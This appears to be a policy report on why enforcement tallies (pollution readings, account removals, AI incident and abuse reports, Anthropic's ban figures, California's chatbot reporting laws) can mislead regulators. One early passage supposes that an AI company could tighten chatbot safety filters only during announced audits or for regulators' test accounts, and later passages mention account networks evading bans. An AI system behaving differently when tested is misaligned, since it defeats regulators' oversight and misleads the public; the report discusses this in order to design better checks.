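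The average gap was small, at 1.6%, and most of the pollution that the monitors missed was no worse than what they recorded. But the gap was larger when a reading might have put a city in breach. An audit of the monitors would not have found the gap, because nobody had tampered with them. Zou could detect it only because satellites also passed over on the other five days.

In China, pollution near power plants returned in the months after inspectors left, but American polluters apparently adjusted from one day to the next. An AI company could adjust faster still, because a chatbot's safety filter depends partly on settings that engineers can change in minutes. The self-reviews by Shanghai's platforms in 2026 had known start and end dates, so a platform could have tightened its filters only for those six weeks. A company might also apply stricter filters only to the accounts or network addresses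 from which officials run their tests. These are possibilities, not findings about any company. To detect such changes, a regulator would need the equivalent of Zou's satellites, such as testers who use ordinary accounts on dates that the companies can't predict.

### Automatic monitors in China

China's government eventually replaced much of the air quality reporting by local officials with automatic monitors that send readings directly to the central authorities. Greenstone, He and colleagues tested whether this changed what cities reported in a 2022 study. According to the American Economic Association, they used news reports to find exactly when each of 123 cities, with 654 monitoring stations in total, made the switch, and then compared the readings just before and just after it.

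Reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately after automation, and the increase lasted. Satellite measurements showed no change in true air quality. If the automatic readings are right, cities had previously been reporting only about three-quarters of their actual PM10. Cities switched to the new monitors on different dates, which helps rule out changes in the national economy or the weather as explanations, since those would not have followed each city's switch.

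The false figures had probably harmed people. After automation, online searches for face masks tripled and searches for air filters rose by 20%, so residents would apparently have taken more precautions earlier if they had had accurate information. As with recorded violence in England, the official figures got worse because recording had improved.

Greenstone and colleagues found less under-reporting in richer cities, whereas Ghanem and Zhang had found stronger signs of manipulation in cities with a higher income per person. Ghanem and Zhang looked for a break in the reported figures at the blue-sky limit, which reveals only cities adjusting near misses. Greenstone and colleagues measured the jump in reported pollution at automation, which captures every kind of under-reporting, including a constant subtraction like the third city's in the example. Richer cities may therefore have cheated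 more selectively and poorer ones more generally, though neither study tested this.

Automated monitoring made cheating harder but did not end it. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that police arrested five environmental officials in Xi'an for stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors. It also describes a new industry of consultants who falsify emissions data for firms. *Local Monitoring Stations Under-Report Air Pollution in China* describes a *PLOS One* study that found statistically significant differences between readings from official stations in five large Chinese cities and readings from stations run there by US embassies and consulates, which local governments did not control.

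An AI regulator could try something similar by requiring chatbots to send it automatic records, such as how often the safety filter blocks a request. Unlike a pollution monitor, which measures a physical quantity, the filter produces a count that depends on which conversations it classifies as dangerous. The count would leave out any harmful conversation the filter missed, and the company could lower the count by making the filter less sensitive. Automatic records would prevent a company from altering its numbers afterwards, but the regulator would still need to check a random sample of the conversations that the filter had let through.

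### Auditors in Gujarat

Regulators often rely on private auditors for this kind of checking. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in an experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

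The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants, and chose about half of the plants at random for a new system that lasted two years. Under this system, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants soon after the audit, without warning the auditor. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones.

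Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates from chimneys, while the repeated measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, as in the Chinese cities. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant had complied. The plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average in response, mostly because the dirtiest plants improved.

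These plants already knew how much they polluted, so they probably cleaned up because the regulator would now find out. But Duflo and colleagues changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered most. A regulator that adopted only random assignment of auditors, for instance, could not count on the same result.

The platforms that reviewed themselves for Shanghai's internet office had an even stronger conflict of interest than Gujarat's auditors, because no outside auditor was involved. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the city could learn more by assigning testers to platforms at random, paying them from a common fund and repeating a share of their tests. Checking testers by repeating their work would be harder than it was in Gujarat, because two honest testers may disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous,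 while two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. Without a detailed marking guide, paying testers for accuracy would reward them for guessing what the second tester would decide.

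## What happened when removals were checked against an independent measure?

Researchers can sometimes compare a removal total with a separate measurement of what the removals were supposed to change. The clearest recent case is in Australia, where the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed children before and after platforms closed their accounts. Outsiders can therefore compare the regulator's published total with what the children reported. Other researchers have made similar comparisons for Facebook posts, fake accounts and online hate, and in a few cases found that removals reduced harm.

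### Australia's 4.7 million accounts

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that break the law face penalties of up to A$49.5 million, but children and parents face none. eSafety, the country's online safety regulator, named ten platforms that it thought the law covered, including YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram and Facebook. The day after the law took effect, eSafety legally required them to provide figures, and in January 2026 it announced that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

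Ministers treated the total as a sign of success. The law "is working", according to *4.7 million accounts deactivated, removed or restricted*, a joint press release from the Prime Minister of Australia and the communications minister, Anika Wells. Wells said every deactivated account "could mean one extra young person with more free time". The eSafety commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, claimed in her office's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* that its work was "already delivering significant outcomes". She also cautioned that it was too early to say whether the platforms were fully complying, and said the real test was whether harm fell.

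The regulator was more careful two months later. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a compliance update, warned readers not to infer a platform's compliance from the number of accounts it had closed, and explained why that number differs from the number of children affected. Many children have accounts on several platforms, or several on one. Some of the accounts were dormant, but platforms had to close those too, because a child who lost an active account could otherwise have gone back to an old one. Some companies also use one login for several services, so a company could restrict a child's access to a service the child had never opened.

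### What the children reported

eSafety had surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with a parent, in November and December 2025. In March and April 2026, about three months after the law took effect, it questioned 1,021 of these families again. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the two sets of answers from the 803 children who were still under 16. The table gives the share of these children who had used each platform in the previous four weeks, and the share who had used it and had their own account.

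| Platform | Own account, before | Own account, after | Any use, before | Any use, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 33.2% | 23.3% | 78.0% | 73.6% |
| Snapchat | 28.6% | 23.3% | 31.5% | 27.9% |
| TikTok | 28.2% | 21.7% | 35.8% | 34.6% |
| Instagram | 21.6% | 19.3% | 26.4% | 25.5% |
| Facebook | 12.4% | 11.2% | 17.3% | 17.2% |
| Any of the ten platforms | 52.4% | 42.1% | 85.9% | 81.5% |

Account ownership fell by about ten percentage points and use by about four. The drops in Instagram and Facebook accounts were too small to distinguish from chance. About three in five children used social media at least daily in both surveys.

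About 13% of all the children had an account before the law but not three months later. Most of them still used the platforms without one, and only 3% of all the children had both lost their account and stopped using the platforms. Another 5% had got an account since the first survey.

Watching YouTube without logging in is legal at any age, so continued use is not necessarily a violation. Watching without an account may also do less harm, because the platform can't send the child notifications and has less data on what will keep them watching. One child complained to eSafety that viewing as a guest was "limited". The survey didn't measure what children saw on the platforms, so it can't show whether being logged out made much difference.

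The survey also helps to interpret the 4.7 million removals. Before the law, 52.4% of children had an account, and 34.7% of those children told eSafety that a platform had shut one down because of the law. Australia has about two million children aged 10 to 15, so this would be roughly 360,000 children. If they had owned all 4.7 million accounts, they would have lost an average of 13 each. Most of the accounts must therefore have been ones that the children weren't using or hadn't noticed losing, or that belonged to people outside the survey's age range. The share of children with any account fell to 42.1%, a drop of only about 200,000 children.

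### Why so many children kept their accounts

Half of the children who still had an account (50.2%) said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37.1% said that their account listed an age of 16 or above, and 18.2% said that the platform had checked their age and got it wrong. Smaller shares said that they had used a trick such as make-up or someone else's ID (12%), had help from a parent (10.9%), opened a new account after losing the old one (8.5%) or used a virtual private network, which hides a user's location (7.4%). Children could give more than one reason for still having an account.

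eSafety concluded that the platforms were mainly at fault. Its compliance update adds that some platforms had let children repeat the same age check until they passed, and that some had invited children to take a check even though they had already declared an age under 16. eSafety was investigating five platforms when it published the update, so it had an interest in blaming them. But the children's answers do support its conclusion, since few of them needed much ingenuity to stay.

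Parents reported a larger drop in account ownership than children did, 18 percentage points against 10. In a separate survey for eSafety's *Under the new age restrictions* (2026), conducted in January and February, 898 parents of children aged 8 to 15 reported that the share of children with an account had fallen from 49.7% to 31.3%. The surveys differ in timing and age range, and the parents had to recall the earlier figure. Parents probably also knew less than they thought. Among children who said they had recently used social media, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23.3% before the law to 33.3% after it.

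The law may have caused some of that change, because a child with a forbidden account has a reason to hide it and a parent may assume the platform has closed it. If so, a regulator that relied on parents would have counted some concealment as improvement.

### Other services and children's wellbeing

Some online activity seems to have moved elsewhere. The share of children who used messaging apps at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and the share who played online games every day rose from 26.4% to 29.0%. Use of Pinterest, which eSafety had not listed as covered by the law, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. Use of Reddit rose from 6.1% to 9.4%, even though eSafety had listed it. The children's use of AI chatbots and companions did not change significantly.

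These shifts may not all be displacement. The children were a few months older in the second survey, and the first took place near the end of the school year. eSafety gives the season as a likely reason children reported more homework in the second survey, and it could have affected games and messaging too. A move from TikTok to a group chat with friends may also be what the government hoped for, depending on what happens in the chat, which the survey didn't cover.

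eSafety found no significant change in sleep quality, self-esteem, psychological distress or general wellbeing. When it asked about the effect of the law, 65.4% of children said it had had none, 19.9% said it had been negative and 11.5% positive. Both of the latter groups were smaller than children had predicted. Before the law, 43.8% had expected a bad effect and 19.3% a good one.

The unchanged averages are weak evidence about whether social media harms children, because so few children left it. Suppose losing every account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations, a substantial effect. If 13% of children lost every account and nothing changed for the rest, the average would rise by only about 0.04 standard deviations, which a survey of 803 children would probably miss. If some children lost touch with their friends, the average might not show that either.

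Children's beliefs about their peers changed more than their behaviour did. The share who agreed that most kids their age use social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and the share who thought those without it were missing out fell from 43.3% to 36.3%. This is probably the best early evidence in the law's favour. Many parents allow social media because other parents do, so a belief that fewer children have it could help reduce the number who do. That belief could also fade if children notice that their friends are still online. One parent described a 14-year-old who left Snapchat when the law began, enjoyed being off it, and then returned because the child's friends were all still there.

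### How far to trust the survey

These answers are self-reported, and some children may have denied having accounts because the law discourages it. The survey also covers only the first three months, when platforms were still building their age checks. It asked about signs of compulsive use, such as going without sleep to stay online, but eSafety left fuller questions about online harms to a six-month survey scheduled for June and July 2026.

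eSafety also had no comparison group, so it couldn't separate the effect of the law from the effects of the season, the publicity or the children's ages. It had the beginnings of one. The 1,021 families included 218 whose children were 16 or over by the second survey, and eSafety left them out of the analysis because the law didn't apply to them. If messaging had risen as much among these teenagers as among the younger children, displacement would be a less likely explanation. The comparison would have been imperfect, because 16-year-olds differ from 11-year-olds in many ways.

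Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act*, did use a comparison group. They surveyed 408 adolescents shortly before the law and three months after it, and compared those just under 16 with those just over 16, much as Johnson compared workplaces on either side of OSHA's cutoff.

Barnes and colleagues found little sign that the law had reduced social media use. More than 85% of those under 16 still used the restricted platforms, mostly through their own accounts. But the comparison of daily use at the age limit included only 87 teenagers. The estimated difference was about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 92 points to an increase of 83, which includes almost every possible effect of the law. The researchers had designed the study to detect a difference of 45 points, far more than a law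 in its third month was likely to achieve.

The study's simpler figures do provide some evidence of an effect. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among those aged 14 or 15 and rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 or over. If daily use would otherwise have risen by the same amount in the younger group as in the older one, the law reduced it by 18 percentage points. This is a generous reading, because the older group had only 100 members, and some of them had probably turned 16 between the surveys and could legally return.

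AdNews' *Most under 16's remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) reports that the data company Pureprofile surveyed under-16s about six months after the law began and found 78% still using social media. Only 31% had ever faced a facial age scan, and nearly half of those had passed as over 16. The 78% is close to eSafety's 81.5%, but the two surveys differ too much in their questions and samples to show a trend.

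Meanwhile, the tally has continued to grow. Meta (2026) reported that it had removed over 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by 30 June, including over 500,000 in the lead-up to the law. *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a total of 1,536,000 by 6 December. So Meta removed more accounts in the last five months than in the previous seven, which included the initial removals.

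Meta attributes its progress to better detection, including AI that looks for clues such as birthday posts and mentions of school grades. If that explains the increase, many of the accounts it removed after June had existed since the law began, and the earlier totals looked like compliance even though at least as many violations remained. If the increase came from children opening new accounts after losing old ones, the total could include the same children several times. Meta doesn't give separate figures for old and new accounts, so the increase could be good or bad news.

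Supporters of the law reply that no age limit works perfectly. The government compared the law to minimum drinking ages, according to iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026), and Inman Grant compared it to speed limits, which make roads safer although some people speed. The comparison is reasonable, since a law that many people break can still prevent a lot of harm. But the evidence that speed limits work comes from counts of crashes and deaths, not speeding tickets.

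### Posts that people had already seen

Even a correct and permanent removal of a social media post can fail if it comes too late. In 2023 Ian Goldstein, Laura Edelson and colleagues published a study of more than two million Facebook posts by American news sources from before and during the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. They identified 10,811 posts that had disappeared from Facebook. To estimate the removals' effect, they predicted how many likes, comments and shares each post would have attracted had it stayed up.

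Facebook posts received about 90% of their engagement within 30 hours of posting. Before the riot, removals prevented only about 21% of the engagement that the removed posts would otherwise have received. Nearly a week after the riot, Facebook began to remove older posts, and those removals prevented less than 1%. A tally would have shown a burst of enforcement when each removal was preventing the least engagement.

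Most people who see a post don't react to it, so engagement is an imperfect measure of exposure. News sources also aren't typical of Facebook's users. The removals may have had benefits that the calculation leaves out, such as discouraging publishers from posting similar material.

Delays are common on other services too. In 2025 Bao Tran Truong and colleagues examined a year of records from five large platforms in the EU's database of moderation decisions. Delays varied widely, and some illegal content had stayed online for weeks or months. They then simulated how illegal posts spread through a network and found that removal within hours greatly reduced the number of people who saw them, while slower removal did little. The exact thresholds depend on the model's assumptions about how quickly people share, but the result agrees with the pattern on Facebook. Speed matters only for posts that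 a platform removes, which excludes most of the hateful tweets that Tonneau and colleagues studied.

### Fake accounts

For fake accounts on Facebook, Meta publishes both a removal total and an estimate of prevalence.

| Quarter | Fake accounts removed | Estimated share of monthly users that were fake |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2019 | 2.2 billion | 5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 1.4 billion | 3% |
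| First quarter of 2025 | 1 billion | 3% |

In three months of early 2019, Facebook removed almost as many fake accounts as it had monthly users (about 2.4 billion), yet around 120 million fake accounts remained. By early 2025, removals had fallen by more than half, and the prevalence of fake accounts had fallen too. Between the last two quarters in the table, removals dropped by nearly 30% with no visible change in prevalence.

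The two figures move separately because they mostly count different accounts. Spammers can use software to try to register millions of fake accounts in a day, and Facebook blocks or deletes most of them within minutes, before anyone sees them. The removal total therefore depends largely on how often spammers do this. The fake accounts that deceive people are the ones that survive, and one convincing account running a scam for a year adds almost nothing to either figure.

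Meta's estimate is not fully independent, because the company chooses the sample of accounts and trains the people who review it. Meta also rounds the result, which could hide a large change, since one percentage point is now about 30 million accounts. Even so, an outsider can learn much more about Facebook from the estimate than from the removal total.

### Removals that reduced harm

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) provides some of the best evidence that pressure on platforms can reduce harm outside them. From January 2018, it required large social networks to delete clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint and threatened fines of up to €50 million. Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz found that posts about refugees became less inflammatory after the law. They also found that anti-refugee hate crimes fell more in towns with more far-right social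 media users, by about 1% for each standard deviation of far-right use.

The effect is small, and the method assumes that hate crime in the two kinds of town would otherwise have followed similar trends. Other events of 2018 may have affected far-right towns differently. But police records of attacks don't depend on how platforms count deletions, so a platform could not have produced the result by manipulating its figures.

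This benefit would have been hard to see in the enforcement tally. In its first report under the law, covering the first half of 2018, Facebook said it had deleted or blocked only 362 posts after NetzDG complaints. German authorities later fined the company €2 million for leaving complaints out of that report. Much of the law's effect may have come from posts that platforms deleted under their own rules or that users decided not to write, and a count of NetzDG removals would include neither.

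Removing a whole organisation can also work better than removing its posts. In 2023 Daniel Thomas and Laila Wahedi, researchers at Meta, studied six cases where Facebook removed the known members of a hate organisation at once. They tracked the organisation's audience members who remained on Facebook and compared them with similar users. On average, the audience saw and posted less hateful content after the removals. Those closest to the organisation reacted angrily at first, but also became less engaged over time.

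Meta's researchers could see only what happened on Facebook, and some of the audience may have found the organisation elsewhere. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied this problem in 2021 in two communities that had moved to their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Both attracted fewer members and posts on the new sites. Members who moved with one of them, a forum for Donald Trump supporters, became more hostile. Whether such a removal reduces harm overall therefore depends on how one weighs a smaller audience against a more extreme one.

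Barnes and colleagues contrast the Australian results with Britain's age checks for pornography, after which access to the sites fell by 30–50%. They note that subscriptions to virtual private networks (VPNs) rose, in some cases by more than 1,000%. A British visitor using a VPN appears to be in another country, so part of the measured fall probably came from people who kept visiting the sites through one. Access may still have fallen a good deal, particularly among younger children who would not have thought of a workaround.

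### Why some removals worked better

Timing explains part of the difference. Facebook deletes most fake accounts before they reach a user, and a site that checks ages before entry acts before a child sees anything. The removals after the Capitol riot came when almost no one was left to see the content. NetzDG's 24-hour deadline fell between these extremes. Because engagement on Facebook is so short-lived, a one-week deadline would have achieved much less.

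Coverage matters at least as much. Half of the Australian children who kept an account had never faced an age check on some platform, so the detection rate was low no matter how many accounts the platforms closed. The researcher Amrit Kaur Purba argues in Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily* that passing a restriction is not the same as enforcing one. The threat of a large fine cannot fully explain success, since Australia's and Germany's laws both included one.

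Removals also last longer when it is hard to come back. An Australian teenager can open a new account with a false birth date in a few minutes and find the same friends, but a hate organisation that loses all its leading members at once has to rebuild its network, and its audience may drift away in the meantime. Deleting those members one at a time would have added as many accounts to the tally, but after each deletion the remaining members could have kept the group together.

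These explanations are tentative because the studies measured different things, from account ownership to violent crime, and nobody has varied the speed, coverage or permanence of removals while holding the rest constant. Where removals worked, the people removed also had less reason to return than a 14-year-old whose whole class is on Snapchat.

AI chatbots resemble the Australian accounts more than the hate organisations in one respect, because the creator of a deleted bot can republish it under a new name within minutes. Deleting a bot also does nothing for people who have already talked to it, as with the news posts on Facebook. If a platform changed the underlying model so that no bot built on it would encourage self-harm, the change would take effect before any conversation and cover every copy, and the platform might not delete any bots.

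## What do counts of AI incidents, safety reports and banned accounts show?

A count of deleted bots measures what enforcers did, so people who want to know about harm often look for a count of harmful events. Several now exist for AI. The OECD logs incidents from the news, child-protection groups collect reports of abuse involving AI, and new laws oblige AI companies to tell governments about some dangerous events. All of these count reports, however, and the number of reports depends on much more than the amount of harm:

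reports = users × incidents per user × share noticed × share of those reported × reports per incident

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms one in 10,000 of them in a year, causing 1,000 incidents. If its developer notices 20% of these and reports half of those it notices, the reported count is 100. The next year the number of users doubles and the risk to each user halves, so there are again 1,000 incidents. But the developer now notices 40% of them, and a new law requires it to report every incident it notices. The reported count rises to 400, although the number of incidents is the same and the product is safer for each user.

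### Incidents in the news

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. It defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, a violation of human rights or harm to communities. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor finds incidents and hazards. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day, groups them by event and passes on the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one classifies the rest from a summary. Models then classify each article separately, and if the articles disagree with the event's label, the event takes the most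 common label among them. Another model compares each new event with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor, to avoid counting the same event twice. The OECD says in one place that around 10 incidents and hazards a day remain, and in another that 30 do.

The monitor logged China's September 2026 announcement of 5.6 million removals as an AI incident. The entry, OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content*, gives the machine-written explanation that the government's removals and penalties "confirm that these harms are materialized". OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* also treats a regulatory action as an incident. The OECD warns that the monitor's entries do not represent its official views.

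The label is defensible, because fake disaster footage does mislead people and the Chinese regulator gave examples of it. But this classification lets enforcement raise a count of harm. A country whose regulator announces its campaigns will appear to have more incidents than one whose regulator ignores the same content. The entry also uses the date of the announcement, although much of the content had been online earlier. The 5.6 million removals count as one incident, as would a single wrongful arrest caused by facial recognition.

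Some of the OECD monitor's rules can also change its count. Until November 2024 it used an older classification method, and the OECD has been reclassifying earlier events for consistency. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so coverage of a court ruling on an old case is likely to become a new event. The OECD accepts that news reports capture only a subset of incidents. It plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would make the monitor more complete but also make its count depend more on how active regulators are.

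An OECD paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, avoids part of the problem by sorting incidents into 14 themes and comparing each theme's share of coverage over time, because a general rise in reporting on AI doesn't affect the shares. The shares still reflect what editors find interesting, and a theme's share can fall while its incidents become more common if another theme grows faster.

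### Child-abuse reports with an AI label

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the American clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. US law requires online companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to its CyberTipline, and members of the public can report it too. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* puts the number of reports connected with generative AI at 4,700 in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

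Amazon's checks of its own training data produced 1,098,047 of the 2025 reports. Before training its models on public web data, Amazon scans the data for known abuse material, and its software reported each apparent match to NCMEC. Amazon later had people review the reports, confirmed 4,376 and retracted the other 99.6% as false positives. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, Amazon (2026) repeated these figures and promised more detailed reports. None of the 1,098,047 reports concerned AI-generated material.

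Few people knew this in July 2025, when the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. Riana Pfefferkorn, who had studied how companies report AI-generated abuse material, wrote in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the press release for a Senate bill cited the article as evidence of an alarming rise in AI-generated material. The explanation became public only in January 2026, when Bloomberg asked Amazon what its reports contained.

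The AI label comes from a single "Generative AI" checkbox on the reporting form. According to NCMEC's technical documentation, a ticked box means the file is believed to contain AI-generated content, but companies also tick it when they find old abuse images in training data or when a user asks a chatbot for such material. They can explain what they mean in a text field. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports left out even the file in question, and that a better form would help only if companies chose to give details.

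NCMEC has since divided the other reports into categories. More than 182,000 involved people who possessed or generated AI-made abuse material, or tried to.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Amazon's checks of training data | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | over 7,000 |
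| Users uploading a file and using text prompts to try to generate it | over 30,000 |
| Users using AI to engage with or alter an abuse file, without text prompts | over 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |
| Unclear role of AI | over 133,000 |

Depending on the definition, the number of AI-related reports in 2025 could be 7,000, 182,000 or 1.5 million. Pfefferkorn concluded in January that reports of AI-generated material were rare and had not increased massively. The breakdown, published later, makes "rare" look too optimistic. Without Amazon, the categories add up to about 330,000 reports, five times the total for 2024. Growth excluding Amazon was probably larger, because the 2024 total may include many of the roughly 31,000 reports that Amazon's AI unit filed that year. But the breakdown can't show how much of the growth came from more abuse, more users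 of AI tools or more companies checking uploads.

The label also misses much AI-generated material. NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 AI-generated images and videos in reports from 2023 to 2025, but the companies that sent the reports had marked only about 11,000 files as AI-generated.

A new legal duty to report can raise a count even faster than new software can. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) reports that online platforms filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes the rise to the REPORT Act, which made such reports compulsory between those years, and thinks the higher figure is more realistic. If so, the 2023 figure was misleadingly low because companies were underreporting.

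Reports from AI developers are also rising. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 CyberTipline reports for the first half of 2026, up from about 75,000 a year earlier, according to figures Pfefferkorn cites. OpenAI's report on the earlier period explained that the total includes follow-up reports and that the company may report the same user or item several times. *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* notes that changes in a platform's automated moderation or reporting criteria can also raise the number. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported 5,005 "pieces of content" for the second half of 2025 and 15,079 "reports" for the first half of 2026. Because the units differ, these figures don't establish that the number tripled.

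### Banned accounts

Anthropic also publishes how many accounts it bans. The table gives its rounded figures, with two percentages calculated from them.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals as a share of bans | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% |
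| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% |

The newest row comes from the July 2026 update of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting*. The others come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. Misuse may have become more common, Claude may have gained users, or Anthropic may have improved its detection. Anthropic gives neither the number of users nor the reasons for the bans, so outsiders can't tell which of these explains the rise. Anthropic has also broadened its description of the count. In August 2025 it described bans for violations of its usage policy. By January 2026 it also included violations of its terms of service and its policy on supported regions, so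 the count might now include a student who logged in from an unsupported country as well as a criminal writing malware. The January edition already used the broader wording, though, so this change doesn't explain the jump in 2026.

Appeals are the most useful context Anthropic provides. As with removed posts, successful appeals give a rough minimum for the number of mistakes, here 42,000 accounts in six months, or about one ban in 270. The success rate of appeals tripled, which could mean that bans became less accurate or that reviewers became more willing to admit mistakes.

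The figures also don't show how many people Anthropic banned. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes companies that resell access to Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts, partly so that rival laboratories can train their own models on its answers. When Anthropic bans one account, a new one replaces it. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts, so banning them all would have added more than 20,000 to the tally for one offender. If the network then rebuilt itself, Anthropic could count the same offender another 20,000 times.

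OpenAI's transparency page doesn't include a count of bans. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that when the company bans someone, it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, but it doesn't say how often that works.

### What California and the EU ask firms to report

Governments have begun to require reports from AI companies. California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

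From 1 July 2027, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires each operator to report every year the "number of times the operator has issued a crisis service provider referral notification" in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. Operators must also describe their protocols. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data.

The law makes it hard to use the referral figure as more than a count. The report may include "only the information listed", which leaves out the numbers of users, conversations and people whose distress the chatbot missed. The operator must use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't have to report how accurate those methods are.

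Suppose that 10,000 users of a chatbot express suicidal thoughts in a year, and the chatbot recognises 30% of them and refers each one once. The operator reports 3,000 referrals. If the operator improves detection to 90% and nothing else changes, it will report 9,000 the next year. It would also report 9,000 if detection stayed at 30% and the number of users expressing suicidal thoughts tripled to 30,000. The chatbot misses 1,000 people in the first case and 21,000 in the second.

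Referrals can also rise because the chatbot shows the hotline number to a novelist asking about a character's death, or repeats it ten times in one conversation. The count doesn't show whether anybody called the hotline. Operators would have a reason to make their detection less sensitive if the press treated a high figure as a sign of a dangerous product, and if the press treated it as a sign of care, they could raise it by adding the hotline number to every sad conversation.

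An earlier version of the bill would have given the public somewhat more information. According to a California Legislature analysis, it required operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself. The second number would have counted a fault in the product, though operators would have had little incentive to look for it. The earlier version also required regular audits by an independent third party, which could have checked both numbers. The final law omits both counts and the audits.

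The meaning of a referral may change again. In September 2026 California enacted SB 1119, which amends the section of SB 243 that contains the duty to refer (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the new law requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, and can make operators liable if they fail to act. Operators who fear a lawsuit may set their detection to react to weaker signs, which would raise the count of referrals. Some teenagers may also stop telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts if they expect their parents to hear of it, which would lower the count.

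California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable AI models to report each "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Each report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident involved the developer's own internal use of a model, according to the text of the section reproduced by Counsel Stack. Members of the public can also report incidents.

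The public will see much less than the office does, because the individual reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report of "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due that day. The yearly report will not identify the models involved (CalMatters, 2025).

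A low number in that report could have several causes. The law defines critical safety incidents narrowly, and some categories require death or bodily injury. It did not cover a 2026 hack involving OpenAI, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks that omission was a mistake. The yearly report also includes only incidents the office has reviewed, and the office may choose whether to review reports from the public. The office may also let developers follow an equivalent federal rule, even one that doesn't require them to report to California. California's count could then fall while the number of incidents stayed the same.

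The number could also rise because California widened its rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom gave the order in September 2026 after alarm over rogue AI incidents. Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also enacted incident reporting for frontier AI, so anyone who adds up the states' totals could count one incident three times.

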